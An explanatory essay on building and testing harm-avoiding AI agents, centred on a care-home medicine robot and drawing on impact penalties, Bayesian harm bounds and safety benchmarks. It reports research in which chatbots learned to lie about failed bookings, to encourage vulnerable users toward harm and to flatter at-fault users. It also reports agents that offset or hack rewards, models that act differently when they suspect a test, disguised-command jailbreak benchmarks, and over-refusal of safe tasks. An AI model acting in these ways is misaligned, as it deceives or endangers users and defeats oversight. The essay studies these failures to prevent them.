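κ + √((C − 1) × κ × (1 − κ))

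If κ is 2.5% and C is 2, at most 18% of returned answers are harmful, however many candidates the system searches. The bound rules out a collapse to 99.96% harmful answers, but it is loose and can't remove harm present at the start. Limiting movement can also prevent useful changes. With the reward model that lowered harm to 6.8%, a method that limited movement returned harmful answers 8.7% of the time. For the same reason, keeping a robot close to its old policy is a poor safeguard if the old policy drove too fast.

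Asking a person helps most when the decision is close and there is time to wait. The medicine robot's preference changes when the estimate for a fast trip crosses 0.0012, so it could ask a carer whenever its five predictors give estimates on both sides of that figure. The carer may know that the resident in the corridor is unsteady today. But the robot won't ask if all the predictors are wrong in the same direction, and nobody can answer in the half-second before a collision. If the robot makes 200 trips a day and asks about a tenth of them, the carers must answer 20 questions a day and may start approving trips without checking them.

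### Bounding harm over plausible hypotheses

An ensemble is an informal way of considering several explanations of the data. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a formal version. The system starts with a list of hypotheses about how the world works and gives each a prior probability. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as data arrive, and blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible hypothesis predicts too much harm.

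To decide which hypotheses count, the system ranks them from most to least probable. It keeps a hypothesis if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it. Suppose four hypotheses about a fast trip remain:

| Hypothesis | Probability given the data | Share of the running total | Predicted injury probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1.00 | 0.0002 |
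| B | 25% | 0.29 | 0.0005 |
| C | 10% | 0.11 | 0.004 |
| D | 5% | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The weighted average prediction is 0.0009, so a blocking threshold of 0.001 would allow the trip. With α at 0.1, the system keeps A, B and C and uses their highest prediction, 0.004, so it blocks the trip. With α at 0.3, it keeps only A and allows the trip.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true hypothesis, the system keeps the true hypothesis at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. While it does, the true risk never exceeds the highest prediction among the hypotheses it keeps. This holds even if the agent's actions affect which data it sees. When observations are independent draws from the same distribution, the system can use a simpler bound that requires only the hypothesis with the largest product of probability and predicted harm. This bound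 holds only after enough data, and the theorem doesn't specify how much.

These guarantees hold only if the true hypothesis is on the list, the system calculates the probabilities correctly, and someone has specified what counts as harm. A long list also forces α to be tiny. The paper's experiment had 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, so a 95% guarantee would require α to be below about 0.00005.

The experiment gave an agent ten actions with unknown average rewards and up to 25 turns. An explosion ended the episode if any single reward exceeded a threshold, so pursuing high rewards conflicted with staying safe. With α close to 0, the system blocked almost every action and the agent earned little reward. Explosions were frequent when α was close to 1, because the system blocked too few actions. Values in between did about as well as blocking based on the average prediction, sometimes slightly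 better and sometimes worse. The bound therefore had no clear practical advantage over averaging in this small test, although averaging has no comparable guarantee.

Even when the agent knew the risk exactly, a generous limit wasn't safe. An agent that takes a 10% risk of an explosion on each of 25 turns has a 93% chance of at least one, so the limit on a single action must be much stricter than the risk people would accept over a whole day.

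Bengio and colleagues leave several problems open, including how to limit excessive caution, how to search for the most cautious plausible hypothesis while the agent is running, and how to correct for errors in a learned estimate of the bound. The last problem is serious because an agent could learn to exploit the estimate just as it exploits an ordinary predictor.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues for a "Scientist AI" that keeps considering several explanations, because a system that commits to one can become confident and wrong. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops this proposal into a predictor that is trained only to explain a fixed set of data and is never rewarded for the effects of its predictions. Separate code uses the predictor as a guardrail, blocking an action if it would raise the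 predicted odds of harm too much compared with not acting.

The 2026 paper addresses the fear that a capable predictor might understate harm in order to bring about some outcome. It argues that this would take coordinated errors across many questions, that few of the possible predictors make such errors, and that nothing in training favours those few. It proves, under assumptions that formalise this argument, that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. However, it excludes harm from mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. If the medicine robot's predictor had been trained on too few fast trips, its estimate of 0.0005 would be a mistake of this kind.

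## What happens when the harm measure leaves something out

A predictor can be right every time and still lead an agent to treat people badly, if its designers never asked it to predict the harm in question. Suppose the medicine robot has a third option, which is to keep the resident in one room. With nobody in the corridor, it can deliver almost as quickly as on a fast trip, and her injury probability falls to 0.0001. These are the scores with a weight of 2,000 on injury and no other penalty:

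| Option | Reward | Injury probability | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive fast | 10 | 0.002 | 6.0 |
| Drive slowly | 8 | 0.0002 | 7.6 |
| Keep her in one room | 9.5 | 0.0001 | 9.3 |

The robot confines her, although every prediction in the table is correct. A heavier injury penalty makes this worse, because confinement beats slow driving by 1.5 + 0.0001λ at any weight λ. Raising the weight from 2,000 to 20,000 widens the gap from 1.7 to 3.5. At the original weight, the robot goes back to driving slowly only if the designers add a penalty of more than 1.7 for confinement itself. A penalty of 1.7 is equivalent to the one for a 1 in 1,200 chance of hurting her, which seems small for locking someone in.

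*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang, 2021) analyses the general problem, in which a person cares about several features of the world, resources are limited, and the agent's reward covers only some of those features. It derives the exact conditions under which optimising such a reward endlessly makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. In the care home, the limited resource is the resident's freedom of movement, which the robot can trade for speed and safety without losing reward.

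### Harm to other people and later harm

An agent can also push harm onto someone the measure ignores, as when the assistants in the grid experiments froze a bystander. Counting everyone doesn't fully solve this, because the measure can still weight some far more than others. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen et al., 2021) describes three agents who each want to reach an exit quickly. The second has a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. If the first agent gives the second's losses no weight, it crosses the garden. With a weight of 1, it walks around. With a weight of 10, it also spends 50 points on a fence, because keeping the third agent out is now worth 10 × 20 = 200. The third agent then has to take the long way, even though the first agent weighted the third's interests equally with its own.

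Harm that occurs later is easier to leave out. A resident who spends months in one room loses strength and balance. If each delivery that confines her adds more than 0.00085 to her chance of a fall, the injury penalty alone should rule out confinement. But with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a fall 1,000 steps later carries only 0.004% of its full penalty. If training treats each delivery as a separate episode, a later fall doesn't count against that delivery at all.

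Rating a chatbot's answers one at a time also misses harm that develops over repeated use. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) warns that people who repeatedly turn to a flattering model may come to use it in place of human confidants.

### Fewer complaints without better treatment

Many harms are hard to observe, so a designer may penalise complaints instead. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 10 for a fast trip and 8 for a slow one, and loses 5 reward for each complaint. Every fast trip frightens whoever is in the corridor. One resident complains about nine frights in ten, and another, who has dementia, complains about one in ten. The expected reward for a fast trip is 10 − 4.5 = 5.5 past the first resident and 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 past the second, so the robot slows down for the first resident and keeps frightening the second.

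Language models have learned to single people out in this way. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted that its ticket-booking tool had failed, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked about temptations such as drugs or violence, and some gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2% of users did so, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them, while giving everyone else suitable advice.

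The users were language models, and their background descriptions included hints about which were gullible. Williams and colleagues report that the result doesn't depend on these hints. But the result applies to real people only if some of them reward harmful advice, which seems plausible for a small minority.

The results of their attempts to fix the problem are more worrying for anyone planning a harm penalty. They had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk people out of booking instead, which the second model was less likely to catch. Mixing in standard safety data improved the chatbot's scores on safety benchmarks but barely reduced the harmful encouragement, even when safety data made up three quarters of the training data.

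A model behaves differently when it can't tell its users apart. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a chatbot on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share of these users from 0% to 50%, then tested the chatbot on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and others vote on who was at fault.

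The original model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong. Each extra 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in training raised this figure by 3 to 4 points. Asking the chatbot to tell them if they were wrong did not measurably protect at-fault posters. The figure rose by an average of 11 points for those who asked this and 13 points for those who made no request. The chatbot could still distinguish at-fault posters from the others as well as before, but it had become more likely to side with both groups. When the researchers let it see each user's goal in training, it sided with nearly all the validation-seekers, whether or not they were at fault.

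An outside judge doesn't necessarily solve this. Zhang and colleagues replaced the emotional reaction with another model's rating of the whole conversation, under instructions that didn't mention agreement. When the share of validation-seekers rose from zero to 50%, endorsement of at-fault posters who had asked for honesty still rose 13 points, compared with 17 under the original reward. The judge could see how users reacted, so its ratings probably reflected their preferences. A penalty on visible distress would create a similar incentive, since telling upset people that they did nothing wrong often calms them.

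Developers have seen milder versions of this problem in real products. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a production chatbot, reports that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries and flattery are common. A predictor of thumbs-up therefore favoured flattery. It also favoured long answers over clarifying questions, which people rarely rate. The team now uses the predictor only to help rank candidate answers. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for people's well-being, cites OpenAI's withdrawal of overly flattering updates as a sign that the problem isn't rare.

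### Overprotection and offsetting

Some measures leave out who caused the harm. Suppose a resident in the corridor has a 0.001 chance of falling by herself during a delivery, and the care home penalizes the robot for every fall. A slow trip is now worth 8 − 2,000 × 0.0012 = 5.6. Keeping her in one room, where we assume she doesn't fall, is still worth 9.3. The gap grows from 1.7 to 3.7, so the robot has a stronger reason to confine her.

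Krakovna and colleagues produced this kind of overprotection in a small simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so a penalty that compares the world with its starting state treats it as damage. With two of the three penalties they tested, the agent took the dish off the belt, although it could have reached its goal just as quickly without interfering.

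Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing removes this incentive, but it can create another. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so several versions of the penalty continued to apply while it stayed intact. The agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. TurnTrout's *Worrying about the Vase* gives a grimmer example, in which an agent cures cancer and then kills an equal number of people to keep its overall impact low.

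If a harm penalty applies only when the agent makes someone worse off, the agent has nothing to offset after it cures a person. Offsetting returns if the designer adds up injuries across people before comparing them with a baseline. Suppose the robot prevents five falls a year by mopping up spills, and the care home penalises it only if total injuries exceed last year's. Each fast trip adds an average of 0.0018 injuries compared with a slow one, so the robot can make about 2,800 fast trips and injure five people without penalty. The designer can prevent this by calculating harm separately for each person before adding it up.

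Krakovna and colleagues avoid offsetting by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. This comparison alone misses delayed effects, such as those of the drug that slowly damages a patient's kidneys. They therefore simulate what would happen after each option if the agent then did nothing more, and compare the two simulations at every later step. On the day the patient took the drug, an accurate simulation would already show the later kidney damage.

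Doing nothing can be dangerous. If a driving agent does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes, so a penalty that compares outcomes with those of inaction wouldn't penalize the agent for spilling the passenger's coffee. Similarly, a robot halfway through lifting a resident out of a chair could drop her if it does nothing, so the same penalty could treat bruising her arm as harmless.

### Penalising any large change

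Researchers have also tried to avoid listing harms at all, by penalising actions that close off many possibilities. The measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose is called relative reachability:

penalty = average over all states s of max(0, R(baseline, s) − R(current, s))

R(x, s) measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state s. It is 1 if the agent is already there, lower if the trip takes longer, and 0 if the trip is impossible. A simpler penalty depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline. It failed in the box-pushing world because every push cut the agent off from the baseline, so pushing the box into a corner was penalized no more than pushing it somewhere recoverable. Relative reachability penalized the corner push more because it made more states unreachable. Calculating relative reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of states, which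 is impractical outside tiny worlds.

Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals:

adjusted reward = task reward − λ × average over goals i of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

Here Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could still earn if it pursued goal i from then on. The goals don't have to be sensible. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used just one, which was to increase a number that a neural network computed from the agent's view. They tested it in SafeLife, a game with spreading patterns of living cells, where the agent earned reward for building or removing some patterns. Side effects were disturbances to green patterns that the reward ignored. The table compares agents trained with and without the penalty:

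| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without the penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns | 75% | About the same |

This result is surprisingly good for an arbitrary goal, although the agents were tested on the same levels they trained on. In a separate test, agents trained on more levels tended to cause more side effects. The penalty weight also mattered a lot, and when it was too high, the agent stopped moving.

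Both penalties are poorly suited to protecting people because they measure what the agent can still do. If the robot locks the resident's door, its own options hardly change, because it can unlock the door at any time. Turner and colleagues show that attainable utility preservation gives only a small penalty to actions the agent can easily reverse. But the resident can't unlock the door herself, and she has still lost the afternoon if the robot unlocks it later. Frightening her may not change the robot's options at all. A penalty on her lost empowerment would at least measure her options instead of the robot's.

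### Listing what is allowed

A whitelist names acceptable changes, rather than harmful ones, and penalises any change not on the list. In TurnTrout's version, the agent tracks the objects around it and estimates what each one is. If its estimate for an object shifts from "vase" to "shards", it receives a penalty proportional to the shift, unless that change is on the list. In 100 random grid worlds, an ordinary agent broke more than 80 vases on the way to its goal. At reasonable levels of sensor noise, the agent with a whitelist finished every level without breaking any.

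Forgetting a whitelist entry usually makes the agent too cautious instead of dangerous, but only if harm shows up as one kind of object turning into another. A resident is still a resident when the robot locks her in, frightens her or lies to her. TurnTrout points out that a whitelist wouldn't penalise passing a strong magnet over a hard drive, because the information is lost while the drive looks the same. Deceiving a person seems similar. TurnTrout also warns that a whitelisting agent may stop other people from making unlisted changes, or put things into protective storage so that nothing can happen to them, which for a resident would mean being locked in.

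### Learning what people mind

Instead of guessing what people object to, an agent can learn it after deployment. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, have the agent collect feedback, train a model to predict a penalty for side effects, and then plan again with this rule:

minimise the side-effect penalty, subject to task reward ≥ best possible reward − slack

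The slack is how much task performance the user will give up. Using it means the user doesn't have to convert dirt on a rug into minutes of delay, but the choice of slack can decide the outcome just as a weight does. The medicine robot's best possible reward is 10. With a slack of 1, slow driving earns less than the required 9, so the robot must either drive fast or confine the resident. With a slack of 2, it can drive slowly, and will if it has learned from feedback that residents mind confinement more than slow driving.

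The method puts completing the task ahead of avoiding side effects, which is acceptable if the robot might dirty a rug but not if it might break a resident's hip. Saisubramanian and colleagues limit it to undesirable but non-catastrophic effects that appear immediately, so it wouldn't cover the strength a resident loses over months. They also propose having a person modify the surroundings, which can remove side effects the agent can't avoid. A care home could mark out a lane for the robot. This is often sensible, but residents may then lose part of their corridor.

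### Valuing another's situation as one's own

The robot that learned to spare a cat, described at the start, used a method called Empathic DQN. Bussmann and colleagues train it to estimate the value of its own situation from experience, and then to imagine swapping places with the other party. The target for training is

β × own value + (1 − β) × γ × value of being in the other's place

where β is selfishness. At 1, the robot ignores the other party, and at 0 it considers nothing else. Less selfish robots took longer to learn how to survive.

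In a second test, the robot shared nine batteries with a simulated human who moved at random. The first battery either of them collected was worth 1 point, the second 0.9, and so on. A selfish robot hoarded batteries. The division was most equal when β was 0.5, and the robot ended up with fewer batteries than the human when β was 0.25.

Sharing worked because both parties valued batteries in the same way. If the medicine robot imagined itself in the resident's place, it would evaluate her room using its own rewards. These include nothing for fresh air, company or the freedom to leave, so it might judge any room with a charging point to be comfortable. Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge that many rewards don't transfer between agents. Their method also handles only one other party, and in the experiments the robot always knew where that party was.

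Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues use estimates of what others value for themselves. In the simplest version, the agent receives an addition to its reward when it finishes:

addition = γ × α × expected future reward of the others

where α sets how much the agent cares. In a variant where two agents acted at once, both needed the same key to build a box. With α below about 0.011, the first agent left with the key, and the two scored −24 and −123. Above that, it returned the key, which cost it 1 point and saved the other 90. Above 1, it let the other go first, which merely swapped the costs of waiting, with scores of −33 and −25. Very little concern for others is enough when consideration is cheap.

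This approach would penalise confinement if the estimates included the resident's wish to go out. The paper leaves open how to obtain realistic estimates, which is the difficult part. The approach also has a loophole, because the agent may put off the penalty by never finishing its task if the others' future looks bad enough.

### Screening plans against human rights

Legal systems already broadly describe how people should not treat each other. Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, propose that AI systems predict whether a designated court or similar body would judge that a plan violates someone's rights. The proposal covers only negative rights, which protect people from interference, such as the rights to life, liberty and property. The system would block any plan whose risk exceeded a very low threshold and penalise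 the remaining risk in proportion to its severity.

They set the penalty for a violation at

maximum task reward / p

and describe p as the minimum probability with which the system should respect the right. The formula works only if p is instead the highest probability of a violation that the designers will tolerate. With a maximum reward of 10 and a tolerance of 0.001, the penalty is 10,000, so any plan with a higher risk loses more than the task could ever earn.

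For the medicine robot, if every injury counts as a violation, slow driving scores 8 − 10,000 × 0.0002 = 6, and fast driving scores −10. If the predictor gives a 95% chance that judges would call the locked door an unlawful restriction of liberty, confinement scores below −9,000. The designers did not have to anticipate confinement, because the law already covers it. I think this is the most useful feature of the proposal, and none of the impact penalties has it.

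Other harms are not violations. A robot that startles a resident every evening probably breaks no law, and neither does one that never brings her medicine, since negative rights don't oblige anyone to help. Bajgar and Horenovsky also discuss the risk that a system will switch from a blocked plan to the most similar one that is still allowed. Instead of locking the resident in, for example, the robot could leave the door open but put her walking frame out of reach.

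A system that predicts judges' decisions also has an incentive to influence the judges. Bajgar and Horenovsky suggest letting judges increase penalties once long-term effects are visible, and randomly withholding some plans so that judges can assess descriptions of plans the system never had a chance to carry out. They regard the problem as unsolved and offer a framework for others to build on, but not a working system.

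### The trouble with adding more terms

Designers could add a penalty for each harm they discover, first for confinement, then for fright, boredom and lost strength. Each new term needs a weight, and the total penalty can be too large even if each weight is reasonable. If ten new terms each subtract 0.8 from the value of a slow trip, that value falls from 7.6 to −0.4 and the robot stays parked.

Terms also overlap, so the total penalty depends partly on how many terms someone happened to write for each kind of harm. Locking a door could incur penalties for confinement, lost autonomy and distress, while lying might incur only one. Harms to different people also need weights, and as the fence example showed, weighting harm to one person heavily can place a burden on another. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues note that people's rewards may be on very different scales, which makes fair weights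 hard to choose.

Rewarding the agent for doing good to offset a harm is riskier still. Suppose the robot earns 10 for a delivery that takes 100 steps, or 0.1 per step. To make up for residents' isolation, the designers add 0.2 for each step it spends talking with them. The robot now earns most by talking all day and delivering nothing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses this kind of mistake and shows that even a small reward for an intermediate stage can keep an agent there, if reaching the real goal commits it to a long period with little reward. A penalty for isolation beyond a baseline would limit the damage, as it does for lost autonomy.

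I would still include separate terms for the harms designers can foresee, and use a rights check as a backstop for the rest. Zhuang's analysis also supports revising the objective over time, which can lead to better outcomes than keeping an incomplete one unchanged. But someone has to notice what is missing. A confined resident has few injuries and may stop complaining after a few weeks, so the care home's records could look better than before.

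## Testing whether the trained agent avoids harm

The care home's injury log can't show harms such as confinement, so the designers need a broader test. They should score the robot with harm measures that weren't used in its training, break the results down by severity and by person, search for failures, vary the test conditions, and keep testing after release.

### Scoring with a separate measure

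Carers could examine residents after a sample of trips, ask them whether the robot frightened them, and count how often residents leave their rooms. These checks would not rely on the predictor used to train the robot.

In a simulator, designers can check for harm directly. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave six AI models ordinary instructions in scenes with a hidden hazard. One instruction, for example, was to clear a knife off a chopping board when the only free space was a child's toy box. When a model controlled a simulated robot arm, handwritten rules checked whether the scene had become unsafe at any point. When a model only answered in text, there was no scene to check, so another model judged the answer. Alt labelled 50 of the judged answers without seeing the verdicts and agreed with the judge on 48.

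Rescoring the responses with a second judge is an easy further check. Cui and colleagues had two other models rescore the responses of five models on their EmbodiSafety benchmark. Scores changed by at most 1.5 percentage points, and the same model still ranked first. This is reassuring, although all three judges could still share a mistake.

### Reporting more than an average

Suppose the medicine robot injures six people in 30,000 trips, an average rate of 0.0002. The full record might look like this:

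| Who was nearby | Trips | Bruises | Broken bones | Injury rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People standing or walking | 29,400 | 3 | 0 | 1 in 9,800 |
| People sitting on the floor | 600 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 200 |

The average hides a risk 49 times as high for people on the floor, who also suffer all the serious injuries.

Designers learn more from a test that records how far each dangerous event went. *HazardArena* (2026) distinguishes between attempting a harmful action, committing to it and completing it. A pass-or-fail score can also leave out how hard a robot pushes. In an example from *RedVLA* (2026), a robot trying to open a drawer pressed against another drawer with more than 100 newtons. A task score would record only that the drawer stayed shut, but the same force on someone's face would exceed the 65-newton limit for lasting contact.

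The report should also include how often the agent is too cautious, because a robot can avoid injuring people by doing nothing. On EmbodiSafety's single images, Claude Opus 5.5 went ahead without a safety step in 4.6% of the cases that needed one, but it restricted or refused 49.2% of the safe tasks.

### How many trips a test needs

Suppose the designers want to show that the robot injures fewer than one person in 5,000 trips. If the true rate were exactly 0.0002, the probability of n trips without an injury would be (1 − 0.0002)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

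n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0002) ≈ 15,000

If the agent completes 15,000 trips without an injury, the designers can conclude with 95% confidence that the injury rate is below 0.0002 per trip. At 200 trips a day, that takes 75 days. Dividing 3 by the target rate gives the approximate number of injury-free trips needed. A test that allows one injury needs about 23,700 trips for the same conclusion. The designers must choose between the tests before they see the results.

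A robot that barely meets the target will almost always fail this test. To have an 80% chance of completing 15,000 trips without an injury, it must injure only about one person per 67,000 trips, which is 13 times better than the target. The test also provides much weaker evidence about groups the robot rarely encounters. If people are sitting on the floor during 2% of trips, the test includes only 300 such trips, and completing them all without an injury shows only that the injury rate for those people is below 1%.

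These numbers apply only if staff can tell which injuries the robot caused. Suppose a resident falls for reasons unrelated to the robot during one delivery in 1,000, and the care home can only compare total falls with and without the robot. The home would need roughly 430,000 deliveries in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an extra 0.0002 falls per delivery.

The same arithmetic applies to models used as judges. Alt's sample included 33 answers to hazardous tasks that the judge had scored as safe, and Alt agreed with every score. Even with no errors in 33, up to 9% of the answers that the judge scores as safe could be unsafe.

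### Searching for dangerous encounters

Most trips are uneventful, so designers can learn more by looking for the ones that go wrong. In *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) put a simulated worker into models of six industrial workplaces, each with a deliberate safety flaw. Every 200 milliseconds, the worker made one of 36 combinations of walking and bending movements, and the program checked whether an outstretched arm could reach the robot. Eight movements in a row allow about 2.8 trillion sequences, so the study used Monte Carlo tree search, which tries some sequences and then concentrates on the opening movements that led to the most danger.

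The danger score had three levels:

- If the worker touched the robot, it was the estimated collision force divided by the ISO limit for that part of the body.
- If they were within 1.5 metres of each other, it was the same ratio for an imagined collision, multiplied by e^(−distance) and capped at 1.
- If they were further apart or a barrier fully separated them, it was 0.01.

The search received a fixed reward for a collision above the force limit. If a sequence ended without one, the search received a penalty of 1 divided by the danger score. This penalty was 100 for a sequence that stayed far from a collision and much smaller for a near miss.

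The baseline was a search that chose movements at random. Over ten runs in each of six workplaces, the tree search missed the flaw in 1 run out of 60, and the random search missed it in 7. Chance could explain that gap, but the tree search also needed fewer attempts on average in all six workplaces. In one workplace with two robots, each robot had its own laser scanner, and a worker could step into one robot's zone and reach across to the other robot, which kept moving. The tree search found this flaw after 69 attempts on average, and the random search after 174. In its one miss, the tree search had settled on a collision too weak to count.

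Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, tested something closer to the medicine robot, a mobile robot that carries parts across a factory floor. A reinforcement learning algorithm controlled a simulated worker's walking speed and direction. The risk score was

100 × (1 + worker's speed × robot's speed / product of their top speeds)

for a collision, e^(−distance) when the robot was moving nearby, and 0 otherwise. Walking into a stationary robot, or into the back of a moving one, didn't count as a collision.

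When the algorithm was rewarded for the total risk over a sequence, it often found a way to collect reward without causing a collision. The worker stepped in front of the robot, triggered an emergency stop, moved away so that the robot restarted, and then did it again. Rewarding only the highest risk in each sequence fixed this and cut computing time by 19% to 61%.

With this reward, the algorithm caused more collisions than a randomly walking worker in 24 of 27 comparisons, compared with 19 with the original reward. But the variety of collisions hardly improved. The researchers sorted collisions into nine types, by features such as direction and speed. Across the six setups with a laser scanner, the better algorithm found 38 of 54 possible combinations of type and setup, and random walking found 35. A designer who counted only collisions would overestimate how thoroughly the search had covered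 the possible dangers.

Neither search can show that a robot is safe or how often it will hurt people, because both choose the simulated worker's movements to cause collisions. The designers have to find out separately how often real people move in those ways. Suppose a search finds that the medicine robot hits anyone who steps backwards out of a doorway. If residents do this on one trip in 2,000 and half of the collisions cause an injury, this flaw alone injures an average of one person every 4,000 trips, which is above the limit.

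### What simulation can and can't add

Simulation lets designers test situations that would be too dangerous to stage, and repeat them as often as they like. But 15,000 simulated trips establish only the injury rate in the simulator. Running a million more would estimate that rate more precisely, but wouldn't make the simulator more realistic. If no simulated resident sits on the floor, the results provide no evidence about how safe the robot is around residents who do. *From bits to atoms* adds that simulators commonly assume well-calibrated sensors, limited noise, fixed delays and simplified contact. They also reset after each episode, so they don't show whether a robot can recover from a mistake.

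Some physical tests can fill these gaps without endangering anyone. *HazardArena* used a soft mannequin in place of a baby, an unplugged power strip and an unlit cigarette, and a supervisor kept an emergency stop within reach. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) compared a simulation with 864 trials on a real two-armed robot and found that each model refused harmful instructions at a similar rate in both. This supports using the simulation to measure refusals, but it is little evidence that the simulation models the force of a collision accurately.

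*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) notes that a model's prediction can't change what happens next in a recording. Recordings of real trips can therefore test the harm predictor, but not whether the robot would have reacted well to its warning.

### Changing the conditions

Alt presented each hazard in six ways, from a chat question about an imaginary robot to direct control of a simulated arm, and gave the model the same information about the hazard each time. The share of episodes with harmful actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the arm. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, it rose from 2% to 80%. The three models with publicly available weights accounted for the increase, and the other three showed no measurable change.

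In 73% of the harmful episodes, the model had flagged the hazard before acting, so most of these failures were not caused by missing it. If a model refused, a scripted operator insisted up to three times without giving any new information about the hazard. Models gave in about twice as often when they controlled a robot as in chat. On the real two-armed robot, two models that had refused 76% and 100% of harmful requests in text refused none in 201 trials.

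Poor sensing is another change to test. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* reports that robots exceeded an accepted risk threshold in 27% of tests by the research group RoboCurve, and in 88% when the group blurred the camera images. The article doesn't explain the threshold, but the large increase is a good reason to test the medicine robot with a dirty lens and at night.

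If an agent behaves better when it recognises a test, its score will make it look safer than it is. In early versions of SayDo, models that met a hazard straight away often suspected they were being tested, so Alt put one or two ordinary tasks first.

### What behaviour reveals about an agent's beliefs

It would help to know how much harm an agent expects its decisions to cause, but Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that we can't determine this from the agent's behaviour. They treat an agent as if it had an internal causal model and chose the best action according to that model, and they call any probability derived from the model a belief. They also assume that the agent correctly predicts the effects of each action in the setting where people observe it.

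The agent's belief about harm stays uncertain for the same reason that a randomised trial can't show how many patients a treatment harms. If a medical agent knows that 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive with treatment, it could believe that the treatment harms anywhere from 0% to 20% of them. It prescribes the treatment either way, so watching it for longer doesn't narrow the range. (The paper's printed formula gives 30% to 50% here, which is the range for patients who survive either way. The 0% to 20% follows from its definition of harm.)

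New settings can also make an agent's choices hard to predict. In the paper's example, an agent chooses between two treatments, one of which works for 60% of patients and the other for 40%. Two causal models fit everything an observer has seen. Patients then start taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure at a new level. Under one model, the first treatment now works for 80% of patients and the second for 20%. Under the other, the figures are 40% and 80%. The observer can't tell which treatment the agent will choose, because the agent could be using either model.

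If the observer knows that something has changed but not how, they can't use the agent's past behaviour to rule out any decision. But they can sometimes prove that the agent will avoid a particular decision if the new condition was already common in the test, or if they have watched the agent in several settings.

A robot that has behaved safely in the care home's east wing may not do so in the west wing, so the designers should test it there too, with a carer ready to stop it. A robot that has behaved well in ten wings will probably behave well in the eleventh, provided the wings are alike. Evidence from inside the agent might also help. *Beyond Behaviour* (2026) examines how robot policies internally represent videos of household hazards at four levels of severity.

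### Current benchmarks and what they leave out

Recent benchmarks mostly test for physical danger. One of the newest, Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-Jailbreak, consists of hundreds of unsafe commands disguised as acceptable ones, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). RoboHarm, the benchmark used in the trials on the two-armed robot, gives robots harmful instructions with little or no disguise. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) reports GPT-6 Astra's results on RoboHarm.

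| Benchmark | What the agent must do | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SayDo | Notice a hidden hazard and decline | Harmful actions with the simulated arm ranged from 10% or less for two GPT models to 90% for Qwen3.8-27B | Alt |
| EmbodiSafety | Choose the right response, explain the risk and give a workable next step | Claude Opus 5.5 led with 56.1% on single images and 61.5% on sequences | Cui and colleagues |
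| RoboHarm | Refuse a harmful instruction | GPT-6 Astra refused 2% and carried out 60% | *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* |
| ASIMOV-Jailbreak | Resist a disguised unsafe command | Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5%, up from 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2 | Infobae |
| RoboShackles | Stay still when moving would cause harm | Ten families of robot policy failed every time | Yin and colleagues |

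GPT-6 Astra did well on SayDo and badly on RoboHarm, so neither score measures how often it causes harm in general. Harm also depends on the software around the model. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* found that GPT-6 Astra refused none of 15 hazardous household instructions and completed the harm in four cases. A separate safety check before the robot acted would have stopped all 15 without flagging any of the harmless controls.

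None of these five benchmarks measures fright, boredom or the strength a resident loses over months indoors. They also use dolls, simulations or generated images in place of people, so they can't show how a frail person would react. Tests of robots rarely cover loss of autonomy. One exception is a study that Lindahl (2025) describes for Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, in which AI models overwhelmingly approved a command to take away someone's wheelchair, crutch or cane. People who use these aids compared having them taken away to having a leg broken.

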